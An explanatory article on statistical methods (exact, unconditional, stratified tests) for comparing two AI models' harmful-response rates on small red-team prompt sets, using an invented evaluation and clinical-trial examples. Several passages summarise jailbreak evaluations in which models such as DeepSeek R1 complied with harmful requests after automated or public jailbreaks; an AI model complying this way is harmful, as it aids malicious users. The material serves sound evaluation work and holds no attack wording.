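# Comparing two AI models' harmful-response rates on small red-team sets: exact tests, stratified tests and g-computation

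## Comparing two models' failure rates on a small set of harmful prompts

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. In the simplest version, an evaluator collects prompts that a safe model should refuse, such as requests for malware, and sends them to the model. A judge, either a person or another program, decides whether each response is harmful. The share of prompts that draw a harmful response is the model's harmful-response rate, or failure rate. When the prompts are attacks worded to get past the model's refusals, evaluators usually call this share the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows that this term has different meanings across studies and even within them.

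A failure rate is hard to interpret alone. Evaluators mostly want to know whether a model fails more often than another model or than the version it replaces. Many red-team sets have only a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, so a gap of several percentage points can amount to a handful of responses. Statistical tests help evaluators judge whether chance could plausibly have produced such a gap, but different tests can disagree on small sets.

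### Who makes these comparisons, and on how many prompts

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the routine among developers: every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and compares the results with those of earlier versions or with fixed thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is a detailed example. One test gives the model control of a sandboxed computer and asks it to carry out 112 malicious tasks in three risk areas: surveillance and unauthorized data collection, harmful content, and abuse at scale. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5, an earlier release, refused 93.75%. In counts, that is 16 failures against about 7. (The Opus figure averages runs with and without extended reasoning.)

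In another test in the same document, which ran 61 malicious coding prompts ten times each, the two models ranked in the opposite order, with Mythos 5.1 refusing 90.3% and Opus 5 refusing 83.6%. Anthropic gives no error bars for either test, but notes under both tables that the highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error. It does give margins for a broader test of single-turn requests covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. On that test, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time, plus or minus 0.73 points, and Opus 5 did so 96.34% of the time, plus or minus 0.16 points.

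Government evaluators sometimes work with smaller sets still. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared that Chinese open-weight model with several others on 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. It sent the requests first on their own, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks (wordings that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse) worked best on each model. With only 30 requests, each response changes the failure rate by 3.3 percentage points. CAISI explains the error bars on its capability charts in their captions, but mentions none in the caption of the chart comparing these refusals.

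In January 2025, Cisco and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1, then a new reasoning model, on 50 prompts drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. An automated jailbreaking algorithm succeeded on all 50, and Cisco's text reported the 100% attack success rate without error bars. In the same test, OpenAI's o1 had a rate of 26% and the remaining models had rates between 36% and 96%, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. As counts, R1 failed on 50 prompts, the second-worst model on 48 and o1 on 13. The gap between R1 and o1 is so wide that the choice of statistical test doesn't matter, but R1 and the second-worst model differ by only two prompts.

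Other comparisons do find very wide gaps. NIST found in 2025 that a later version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US reference models. But many current comparisons concern models with similar failure rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record with reports on 78 models, puts the chance that one attempt breaks a model's chemical-weapons safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for the related GPT-6.2 Sol. On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced an index in *Toward a safer future* that combines five evaluations into one score per model, which makes it easy to rank models even when their scores are close.

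Red-team sets are small partly because writing prompts and checking responses take labour. CAISI's requests each needed a clearly stated malicious purpose, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses, and people on Cisco's team verified the jailbreaks that its software detected. Tests of agents, models that act through software tools, also need a working environment for their tasks. Computing costs explain little, since Cisco reported that its whole assessment cost under $50. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data, which means other evaluators have to write their own. Sorting a set by type of harm leaves even fewer prompts for each comparison. Cisco's 50 prompts covered six categories, or about eight prompts in each.

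Small sets can still be informative about common failures. Kaur calculates how much an evaluator learns from a run with no harmful responses. Suppose a model's true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Such a run on 138 independent prompts halves the odds of the higher rate. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with no harmful responses on all 520 prompts of AdvBench, another public collection, multiplies those odds by only 0.77. Comparing two models on a few dozen prompts therefore provides evidence about failures that happen at least occasionally, but almost none about very rare ones.

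### An invented evaluation

The choice between statistical methods depends on details that published tables usually leave out, such as which prompts each model failed on. The example used here and in later sections is an invented evaluation that includes these details.

The set has 60 harmful prompts, 20 in each of three harm categories. Its writers paraphrased 12 templates, four per category, five times each. Models A and B each answer every prompt once. A fails on 9 prompts and B on 2.

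| Harm category | Prompts | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 20 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Category 2 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Category 3 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 60 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The seven prompts on which only A fails come from three templates, one in each category. Four are paraphrases of one template, two of another, and one comes from the third.

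### The ordinary test

A's failure rate is 15.0% and B's is 3.3%, so the risk difference, A's rate minus B's, is 11.7 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates is 4.5, and the ratio of the odds of failure is 5.1. The risk difference has the advantage of directly showing how many more failures A has per hundred prompts.

The observed difference is an estimate, and another 60 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Each model's true failure rate is its failure rate over that whole population. The null hypothesis is that the two true rates are equal, which means the true risk difference is zero.

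The most familiar way to test it is the Wald test, which divides an estimate by its estimated standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) and compares the result with the normal curve. Write a for A's observed failure rate, b for B's, and n for the number of prompts each model answered. The formula is

z = (a − b) / √[ a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n ]

For the invented data, A contributes 0.15 × 0.85 / 60, or 0.00213, to the sum under the square root, and B contributes 0.033 × 0.967 / 60, or 0.00054. The standard error is therefore 5.2 percentage points. Dividing the 11.7-point difference by the standard error, with both unrounded, gives z = 2.26.

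We use the normal curve to convert z into a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed. Here p is about 0.024. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so by the ordinary two-sample test, A's failure rate is significantly higher than B's. This result is fragile, because one more failure by B would have raised p to about 0.06. We check this result in later sections.

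The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 1.6 to 21.8 percentage points. If an evaluator repeated the comparison many times with fresh prompts, and the formula's assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, in agreement with the p-value, but is consistent with a disadvantage for A anywhere from trivial to very large.

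A test makes a Type I error when it finds a difference between two models that don't differ. The Type I error rate is how often this happens when there is no real difference, and with a threshold of p < 0.05 it should be at most 5%. That limit applies to each test separately, so an evaluator who runs many tests is more likely to make at least one Type I error. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven language models, with 250 outcomes for each, and found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs, without correcting for the number of tests. If all seven models had been equally safe, 21 tests at the 5% level would still have produced about one significant pair on average. Fourteen is far more than that, so the models clearly differ, but any particular pair near the threshold could be a Type I error.

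The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that exists. A test's power is its probability of detecting such a difference, and power is low on small sets. If A's true failure rate were 10% and B's 5%, the Wald test on 60 prompts per model would detect the difference only about 18% of the time. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take roughly 430 prompts per model. A nonsignificant result on a few dozen prompts is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally safe.

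The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's computer-use test. Treating the published rates as 16 failures in 112 for Mythos 5.1 and 7 in 112 for Opus 5 gives a difference of 8.0 points, with a standard error of 4.0 and a p-value of about 0.046. One more refusal by Mythos 5.1 would have raised p to 0.07. The calculation is rough because the Opus 5 figure is an average over two settings. Anthropic states without qualification that Mythos 5.1 scored below Opus 5, but the difference is borderline at the conventional 0.05 significance level.

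When a model fails on every prompt or on none, the Wald formula also makes that model's part of the standard error zero, even though a small test can't establish its true rate exactly. This happens with R1, which failed on all 50 prompts. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's results on 300 prompts that violate its election rules, where the table gives a margin of 0.66 points for Mythos 5.1's harmless-response rate of 99.67% but no margin for the other models' rates of 100%. B's two failures in the invented data are close enough to zero that its part of the standard error may also be too small.

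### The analogy with small clinical trials

Medical statisticians have long faced small comparisons with yes/no outcomes. *Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) examines trials with at most 150 patients, which are common in phase II drug development, in rare diseases and in children's medicine, where recruitment is difficult. The problem maps onto red-teaming fairly directly. The two models correspond to the treatments, the prompts to the patients, and a harmful response to the endpoint, which is the outcome the trial counts. Harm categories correspond to baseline covariates, which are characteristics such as sex or disease severity that investigators record before treatment because they help predict the outcome. The invented evaluation, with 120 responses, is about the size of these trials. The mapping is imperfect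 because both models see the same prompts, with no randomization between them, and because paraphrases of one template may succeed or fail together.

Schnuerch and colleagues compare the three main families of methods that trial statisticians use in this situation. Exact unconditional tests add up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as extreme as the one observed, without relying on a normal approximation. They then take the largest total across the possible values of the failure rate that the two models would share under the null hypothesis. Mantel-Haenszel methods compare the models within each harm category and then pool the results. G-computation, also known as standardization, fits a regression for failure, uses it to predict every prompt's failure probability under each model, and subtracts one model's average from the other's. Its proponents pair it with a robust variance, an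 estimate of uncertainty that stays valid in large samples even when the regression is wrong. For language models, Miller instead recommends analyzing the difference between A and B on each prompt, because both models answered the same prompts.

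## The case for exact tests

The Wald test relies on a normal approximation and on a standard error estimated from only a few failures. Supporters of exact tests argue that a small evaluation doesn't need the approximation. If each response is independently harmful or harmless, a model's number of failures follows the binomial distribution. Two models tested on 60 prompts can produce only 61 × 61 = 3,721 pairs of failure counts, so a computer can calculate the exact probability of each pair.

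Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, call a test "exact" only if its Type I error rate can't exceed the chosen level, whatever the true failure rates are. This limit holds for any number of prompts, even 10, but it assumes that responses are independent, which may not be true when prompts are paraphrases of one template.

Suppose model A fails on 4 of 10 prompts and model B on none. The Wald standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/10 + 0) = 0.155, so z is 2.58. The one-sided p-value, which counts only differences where A fails more often, is 0.005. This is below the 0.025 that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in each direction. B's part of the standard error is zero, as DeepSeek R1's was in Cisco's test.

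### Fisher's test

R. A. Fisher's exact test, from the 1930s, treats the total number of harmful responses as fixed, here 4 out of 20. If the models are equally safe, every set of 4 responses is equally likely to be the harmful set. There are 4,845 such sets, and in 210 of them all 4 responses come from A. The one-sided p-value is therefore 210/4,845, or 0.043, almost nine times the Wald p-value.

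In general, if each model answers n prompts and the two models fail t times in total, the probability that x of the failures are A's is

P(x | t) = C(n, x) × C(n, t − x) / C(2n, t)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. The formula doesn't contain the models' common failure rate. That rate is a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the probabilities but isn't the subject of the test, and fixing the total removes it.

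The invented evaluation has 11 failures in 120 responses, 9 of them A's. The probabilities of 9, 10 and 11 failures by A are 0.0225, 0.0039 and 0.0003, which add up to 0.027. Doubling this gives a two-sided p-value of 0.053, compared with 0.024 from the Wald test, so A's failure rate is no longer significantly higher than B's. If we again treat the published rates in Anthropic's computer-use test as 16 and 7 failures out of 112 each, that difference also stops being significant, with the p-value rising from 0.046 to 0.076.

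Fisher's test also works when a model fails every time or never. In Cisco's test, R1 failed 50 times out of 50 and the second-worst model failed 48 times out of 50. The Wald test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.07 for this comparison. Fisher's test gives 0.25, which is more sensible for a difference of two responses.

The drawback is that only a few p-values are possible once the total number of failures is fixed. With 11 failures split 9 to 2, the one-sided p-value is 0.027. The next possible split, 10 to 1, gives 0.004. As a result, among evaluations with 11 failures in total, the two-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference only 0.8% of the time. Statisticians call a test conservative when its real error rate is below the permitted one. A conservative test has less power, because it misses real differences that it could have detected while keeping its error rate within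 5%.

### Barnard's alternative

In 1945 George Barnard proposed a test that does not treat the total number of failures as fixed. Yates (1984) recounts his example in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*. Adapted to models, the example has A and B each answer three prompts, and A fails on all three while B fails on none. Fisher's p-value is 1/20. But if both models have the same failure rate θ, the probability of this result is θ³(1 − θ)³, which is at most 1/64. Barnard argued that 1/64 was the relevant figure because nobody had fixed the number of failures in advance.

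Tests of this type are unconditional, because they don't condition on the total. They have three parts. The first is the probability of each pair of counts when the models share a failure rate θ. For x failures by A and y by B, it is

P(x, y; θ) = C(n, x) × C(n, y) × θ^(x+y) × (1 − θ)^(2n−x−y)

The second is an ordering, a rule for deciding which pairs are at least as extreme as the observed pair. Adding up the probabilities of those pairs gives a p-value for each possible θ. The third is a supremum, the largest of these p-values as θ runs from 0 to 1. The p-value at the true, unknown θ can't exceed this maximum, so the error guarantee holds.

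Mehta and Senchaudhuri (2003), in *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials*, analyze a vaccine trial in which 7 of 15 vaccinated people and 12 of 15 on placebo caught influenza. Fisher's one-sided p-value is 0.064. The unconditional test gives 0.034, the largest p-value across all possible common infection rates, which occurs at a rate of about 34%. They explain that the unconditional test draws on many more possible outcomes, so its p-values move in smaller steps. Using the largest p-value loses some power, but for two groups with a yes/no outcome, the smaller steps usually more than make up for it. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, similarly conclude that unconditional tests preserve the significance level and generally do better than Fisher's.

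### The choice of ordering

The advantage over Fisher's test depends on how outcomes are ordered. The simplest ordering uses the raw difference in failure rates, so every outcome in which A has at least 4 more failures than B counts as at least as extreme as 4 against 0. The worst case is then a common failure rate of one half, which makes the calculation easy. At that rate, B's number of harmless responses has the same distribution as its number of failures. A's failures plus B's harmless responses, x − y + n, therefore follow the Binomial(2n, 1/2) distribution, like the number of heads in 2n tosses of a fair coin.

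When A fails on 4 of 10 prompts and B on none of 10, A's lead of 4 corresponds to at least 14 heads in 20 tosses. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, 60,460 have that many, so the p-value is 0.058. This is higher than Fisher's 0.043 because the raw difference ranks 4 against 0 the same as 7 against 3, which is a common result when both models fail half the time.

A standardized ordering divides the difference by its estimated standard error:

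z = (a − b) / √[ p(1 − p) × 2/n ]

where a and b are the observed failure rates and p is the rate for both models combined. When failures are rare, the denominator is small, so a lead of 4 to 0 ranks above a lead of 7 to 3. (Using the Wald formula's standard error instead gives the same ordering whenever both models answer the same number of prompts.) In the small example, the standardized ordering drops the outcomes 5–1, 6–2, 7–3, 8–4 and 9–5 from the sum. That leaves 22,120 of the 1,048,576 sequences at a common rate of one half, which is still the worst case, and the p-value falls to 0.021.

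Boschloo's test orders outcomes by their Fisher p-values, then calculates the unconditional probability of a Fisher p-value as small as the observed one. Boschloo (1970), in *Raised conditional level of significance for the 2 × 2-table*, describes this as running Fisher's test at a raised significance level. In samples that aren't too large, the level can often be doubled without breaking the error guarantee. Boschloo's test rejects whenever Fisher's does, and sometimes when Fisher's doesn't, so it is never less powerful. The 2015 paper *Nearly exact sample size calculation for powerful non-randomized tests* found that, among the procedures it compared, Boschloo's test had the best power against almost all alternatives.

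Barnard's ordering, CSM, is more laborious. It starts with the most extreme outcome and repeatedly adds whichever neighbouring outcome keeps the worst-case probability lowest. For general use, Fay and Hunsberger favour an ordering close to Boschloo's. Their preferred ordering ranks outcomes by Fisher's mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed outcome.

The one-sided p-values for the small example and the invented evaluation are as follows.

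| Test | 4 of 10 against 0 of 10 | 9 of 60 against 2 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| Fisher | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| Unconditional, raw difference | 0.058 | 0.118 |
| Unconditional, standardized difference | 0.021 | about 0.015 |
| Boschloo | 0.021 | about 0.018 |

For the invented evaluation, the raw-difference p-value of 0.118 is the chance of at least 67 heads in 120 tosses of a fair coin. It assumes that each model fails on half of all prompts, but the actual models failed on 9% of theirs. At a common rate of 9%, the same ordering would give a p-value of about 0.02. In red-team evaluations, both models often refuse nearly everything, and the raw difference is then a poor choice of ordering. By the standardized test and Boschloo's test, A's failure rate is significantly higher than B's, with two-sided p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04.

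Tests with the same name can use different orderings. In their 1985 paper on what is now called the Suissa-Shuster test, Samy Suissa and Jonathan Shuster used a standardized difference, whereas Schnuerch and colleagues use the raw difference. Schnuerch and colleagues prefer the test to Boschloo's because it works directly on the risk-difference scale, which they want to use to report the result. That is a reasonable aim, but the standardized version also tests whether the risk difference is zero. On the invented data, the two versions give p-values of 0.118 and 0.015, so an evaluator who reports a Suissa-Shuster p-value should also state the ordering.

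### Limiting the unknown failure rate

Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed another way to recover power. Their method searches only a confidence interval for the common failure rate, such as a 99.9% interval, instead of every rate from 0 to 1. It then adds the interval's error probability, here 0.001, to the p-value, which preserves the guarantee. The evaluator has to choose this probability before seeing the data.

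With 11 failures in 120 responses, the 99.9% interval for the common rate ends at about 21%. The largest raw-difference p-value within that range is about 0.072, so the Berger-Boos p-value is about 0.073, much lower than 0.118 but still far above 0.025. The restriction makes almost no difference for the standardized ordering, because its p-value is already nearly constant across plausible rates. Another repair, which Fay and Hunsberger describe, keeps the raw difference and uses the standardized statistic only to break ties. This solves the problem completely in the 10-prompt example, but on the invented data the p-value is still at least 0.085, because a lead of 8 still ranks above a lead of 7 at every failure rate. Choosing a better ordering from the start is more effective than either repair.

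### Exact confidence intervals for the difference

A confidence interval shows how much worse A might be, which a p-value doesn't. An evaluator can get one by inverting the test, which means repeating it for every possible true difference (1 point, 2 points and so on) and keeping the differences it doesn't reject. For each difference, the calculation again takes the worst case over the unknown failure rate. The resulting 95% interval contains the true difference at least 95% of the time.

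The ordering matters here too. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, reanalyse a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest. Seven of 34 children survived for 24 hours on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on a high dose, counts not unlike those in the invented evaluation. Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.054, while an exact unconditional test gives 0.028. The estimated difference in survival is 18 percentage points, and the intervals are:

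| 95% interval | How it works | Limits, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | Normal approximation | 2.9 to 32 |
| Santner-Snell | Exact, raw difference | −6.9 to 41 |
| Chan-Zhang | Exact, standardized, two one-sided tests | 1.9 to 36 |
| Agresti-Min | Exact, standardized, one two-sided test | 2.4 to 35 |

Only the raw-difference interval includes zero, and it is about 50% wider than the others. In the invented evaluation, the raw-difference interval would also include zero and the standardized interval would exclude it, because the standardized test rejects a difference of zero and the raw-difference test doesn't.

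The sources disagree about the two standardized intervals. Fagerland and colleagues prefer Agresti-Min, which is usually shorter and has coverage closer to 95%. Fay and Hunsberger prefer intervals like Chan-Zhang, which limit the error to 2.5% at each end, so an evaluator who finds a difference can also conclude which model is worse, with at most a 2.5% chance of error in that direction. With Agresti-Min, most of the 5% error can fall at one end. Since people comparing models nearly always want to know which one fails more often, Fay and Hunsberger's argument seems stronger here.

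### Testing that a new version is not worse

An ordinary test is a poor check on a new model version because it has low power on a small prompt set, so a worse version can easily pass. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the new version is not unacceptably worse. The evaluator chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate. The null hypothesis is that the new version's true rate exceeds the old one's by at least this margin, and the new version passes only if the test rejects that hypothesis. With a 95% interval for the increase that has 2.5% at each end, the new version passes when the whole interval lies below the margin.

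If A were the proposed replacement for B in the invented evaluation, even the Wald interval would extend to a 21.8-point increase, so A would fail the check at any margin a developer might plausibly accept.

A test set can also be too small to rule out an increase as large as the margin, even when neither version fails. Suppose neither version fails on any of 60 prompts, and the margin is 5 points. The null hypothesis includes the possibility that the old version never fails and the new one fails 5% of the time. In that case, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.95 to the power of 60, or 0.046, so no exact unconditional test can give a p-value below 0.046. To get a p-value under 0.025 when neither version fails, the evaluator needs at least 72 prompts for a 5-point margin and at least 183 for a 2-point margin.

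An exact non-inferiority test can give a higher p-value when the margin is relaxed, even though a looser margin should be easier to meet. Fay and Hunsberger cite an example with 130 failures among 248 patients on the control treatment and 76 among 170 on the new one. The one-sided p-value is 0.0226 with a margin of 2.5 points and 0.0240 with a margin of 2.6 points. This happens because the standardized statistic depends on the margin, so changing the margin also changes how the test orders the possible outcomes. The effect is small, but it could matter near the significance threshold, which is another reason to fix the margin in advance.

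### Whether to condition on the total

The oldest objection to unconditional tests is that they take into account how likely the total number of failures was. Yates accepts Barnard's arithmetic for the three-prompt example. If both models have a failure rate of one half, the chance of exactly 3 failures in 6 responses is 20/64, and the chance that all 3 are A's is then 1/20. Multiplying the two gives Barnard's 1/64. But Yates questions whether the 20/64 belongs in the calculation, because the total number of failures provides virtually no evidence about which model is worse. The total does show how sensitive the comparison was, since a comparison with almost no failures could hardly have revealed a difference.

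Yates illustrates this with a bet. Two groups of 5 have the same failure rate of one half, and someone bets that the first group will have at least 3 more failures than the second. The chance of winning is 0.055 overall, but it is 0.103 if the total number of failures is 5, 0.024 if it is 4 or 6, and zero if it is 2 or less. A gambler who knows the total will beat one who relies on the overall figure, and Yates thinks a significance test should use the same information. Barnard himself had come to agree by 1949.

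Supporters of unconditional tests care about the error rate over all the evaluations that someone might run, in which the total number of failures varies. Fisher's test meets a stricter standard, because it keeps its error rate below 5% for every possible total number of failures, but it has less power as a result. If two models are each tested on 60 prompts and there are 5 failures in total, Fisher's two-sided p-value is at least 0.057, even when all 5 belong to one model. The standardized unconditional test gives a p-value of less than 0.03 for the same 5-to-0 split. An evaluator who mainly needs to limit false alarms across many comparisons has good reason to prefer the unconditional test.

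Yates's argument still has a practical use. In one of his examples, inspectors compared batches of armour-piercing shot with standard shot by firing both at a test plate. If nearly every round penetrated, or almost none did, the test could never reject the batch. Yates recommended recording "No verdict" then, instead of passing the batch. The same label would suit a comparison in which two models produce three failures in total.

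### Conservatism and missing covariates

Even unconditional tests are somewhat conservative, because they limit false positives even at the worst-case failure rate and their p-values still move in steps. Because of these steps, adding data can turn a significant result into a nonsignificant one. Fay and Hunsberger give an example in which comparing 5 out of 9 with 7 out of 7 yields a two-sided p-value of 0.0496. Adding an eighth observation to the second group raises the p-value to 0.051 if it matches the other seven and to 0.172 if it doesn't.

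One response is to give up the strict guarantee and use the mid-p-value of Fisher's test. It is 0.022 for the 10-prompt example and 0.015 for the invented evaluation, both close to the unconditional results. Fay and Hunsberger recommend it when a guaranteed error rate isn't vital. Yates instead suggests reporting the actual p-value and paying less attention to the threshold, since 0.053 and 0.049 represent nearly the same evidence.

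Schnuerch and colleagues see the lack of covariate adjustment as the main limitation of the unconditional test. The test uses only the total counts, so it ignores that some harm categories are much harder for both models than others. In a clinical trial, a test that ignores covariates can't correct for a chance imbalance between the groups, such as more severely ill patients in one of them, and it may lose power. When both models answer the same prompts, they get the same mix of categories, so this imbalance doesn't arise. The test may still lose power, partly because it also ignores which answers were given to the same prompt. Separate exact tests exist for such paired data.

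### Software

Unconditional tests once required too much computation for routine use, but an ordinary computer can now run them easily on a few hundred prompts. In Python, SciPy has included Boschloo's test as boschloo_exact since version 1.7.0. In R, the exact2x2 package covers Fisher's test, Boschloo's test and standardized unconditional tests. According to R-universe's *Exact Tests and Confidence Intervals for 2x2 Tables*, it also provides matching confidence intervals and sample-size calculations. The package's boschloo function gives an interval only for the odds ratio. For the risk difference, R Documentation's *boschloo* directs users to uncondExact2x2 with the method "FisherAdj", whose p-values are close to Boschloo's but don't match them exactly.

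The defaults in statistical software need checking. The Santner-Snell interval performs poorly, but Fagerland and colleagues included it in their comparison because the widely used package SAS offers it. Fay and Hunsberger found that the standard routines for Fisher's exact test in R and SAS calculated the two-sided p-value by one method and the confidence interval by another, so one could indicate a significant difference when the other did not.

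## The case for stratifying by harm category

The tests described so far ignore harm category, but failure rates can differ widely between categories. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight models 264 plainly worded harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories. Of the 192 responses in each category, 3 (1.56%) were unsafe for violent crime and 39 (20.31%) for sexual content. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found a wider range, with models declining about 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialized advice.

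Supporters of stratification therefore compare the models within each harm category, or stratum, and then combine the results. This matters most when the models answer different mixes of prompts. Suppose two equally safe models each respond harmfully to 30% of fraud prompts and 5% of weapons prompts. If A gets 40 fraud prompts and 20 weapons prompts, and B gets the reverse, we expect 13 harmful responses from A and 8 from B. Comparing within categories removes this false difference. Giving both models the same prompts normally prevents the problem, but excluding some responses can make the mixes differ again. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* left out responses that the provider had blocked or the judge couldn't classify, which left 200 responses for GPT-4o and 195 for Claude Opus 3.

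Even when both models receive identical prompts, stratifying by harm category can make the comparison more precise. Some of the variation in the pooled results comes from differences in difficulty between categories and is unrelated to which model is safer.

### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the standard stratified test in 1959. It applies the reasoning of Fisher's test to each category separately, treating the category's total number of failures as fixed. If a category has t failures in N responses, of which n_A are A's and n_B are B's, and the models are equally safe, then A's number of failures follows the hypergeometric distribution, with

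expected value = t × n_A / N

variance = t × (N − t) × n_A × n_B / [N² × (N − 1)]

The test subtracts A's expected failures from its observed failures in each category, adds up the differences, squares the sum, and divides by the sum of the variances. The invented evaluation has 20 responses from each model in each category.

| Harm category | A's failures | Expected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
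| Category 1 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.64 |
| Category 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| Category 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 9 | 5.5 | 2.38 |

A has 3.5 more failures than expected, so the statistic is 3.5² / 2.38 = 5.15, which gives p = 0.023 under a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Treating all 60 prompts as a single category would raise the variance from 2.38 to 2.52 and p to 0.027, so stratification helps only slightly here.

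Some software applies a continuity correction, which reduces the gap of 3.5 by half a failure because counts are whole numbers. This lowers the statistic to 3.78 and raises p to 0.052, so whether A's failure rate is significantly higher on these data depends only on the correction. An evaluator should state whether the software applied it.

The chi-squared approximation also needs enough failures. As Schnuerch and colleagues note, statisticians usually check this with the Mantel-Fleiss criterion. In its usual form, the criterion requires A's expected total to be at least 5 away from both the lowest and highest possible totals. Here the expected total is 5.5 and the possible totals run from 0 to 11, so the invented evaluation barely passes.

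Stratification helps more when compliance rates differ more between categories. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tested two versions of Mistral Large, one trained to act as a "virtuous agent" and the other as a "subordinate agent", on 300 HarmBench prompts in six categories. The virtuous version complied with 42 requests and the subordinate version with 62. Both complied with about 45% of misinformation requests, but neither complied with any in the miscellaneous category. The p-value is 0.031 when categories are ignored and 0.017 with the Mantel-Haenszel test, using counts recovered from the published percentages.

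### Estimating the risk difference

The Mantel-Haenszel estimate of the risk difference is a weighted average of the differences in the separate categories:

d = Σ w_k d_k / Σ w_k, with w_k = n_A × n_B / N

where d_k is A's failure rate minus B's in category k. If both models answer every prompt, the weight is half the number of prompts in the category, and the estimate always equals the raw difference. In the invented evaluation, the differences are 20, 10 and 5 points, and their average is the same 11.7 points as before. Stratification changes only the standard error.

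Sander Greenland and James Robins proposed the simplest standard error in 1985. It inserts the observed failure rates a_k and b_k into the binomial variance for each category:

variance of d = Σ w_k² × [a_k(1 − a_k)/n_A + b_k(1 − b_k)/n_B] / (Σ w_k)²

This gives a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary Wald test, and a p-value of 0.018.

Inserting observed rates makes the estimated variance too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n for n prompts. The shortfall is 5% with 20 prompts per category and 50% with two, and with one the estimated variance is always zero. In 1989, Tosiya Sato and colleagues proposed a variance that also works when there are many small strata. It assumes the true difference is the same in every category, which allows it to combine information from both models. In *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (2025),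 Qiu, Qian and colleagues keep the Greenland-Robins formula but divide by n − 1 instead of n. Their modified variance works with large or small strata and doesn't assume a common difference, but it needs at least two prompts per model in nearly every category.

On the invented data, Sato's formula gives a standard error of 5.0 points and the modified Greenland-Robins formula gives 5.1, so the choice barely matters, but it matters more when strata are small. Qiu and colleagues reanalyse a cancer trial of 156 patients at 21 hospitals, about seven patients per hospital. The estimated difference is 5.7 points, with a standard error of 6.3 by the original Greenland-Robins formula, 7.3 by the modified one and 8.0 by Sato's. A red-team set with many narrow categories would have similarly small strata.

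### When the difference varies by category

The traditional objection to the Mantel-Haenszel estimate is that it assumes the same risk difference in every category. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on clinical trials describes the method as making this assumption. It is implausible for red-teaming, because a category in which neither model ever fails has a difference of zero, even if the models differ by 10 points in another category.

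Qiu and colleagues show that the estimate doesn't need this assumption. If the true differences vary, it still estimates their weighted average, and under fairly mild conditions it also estimates the average difference in the population the cases came from. When both models get the same prompts, the weighted average is easy to interpret, because it is the expected difference in failure rates for a set with this mix of categories.

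The right variance depends on which average is being estimated. Estimating the population average adds some uncertainty, because another sample might contain a different mix of categories, and Qiu and colleagues provide an extra variance term for this. On the invented data the term is practically zero, since the differences of 20, 10 and 5 points vary no more than expected by chance. Qiu and colleagues also prove that Sato's variance can be wrong when differences vary between categories, even for an average over only the cases studied, where Schnuerch and colleagues consider it suitable. The modified variance is therefore the safer default.

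The Mantel-Haenszel test has a narrower purpose than the estimate, because its null hypothesis is that the models are equally safe in every category. Qiu and colleagues warn that it doesn't control the Type I error rate for the weaker hypothesis that the average difference is zero, because its variance is wrong if the models differ in opposite directions in different categories. When both models answer the same number of prompts in each category, however, the formula can only overstate the variance, which makes the test somewhat conservative for the weaker hypothesis. For one response from each model, the excess is proportional to (a_k − b_k)²/4, where a_k and b_k are now the true rates.

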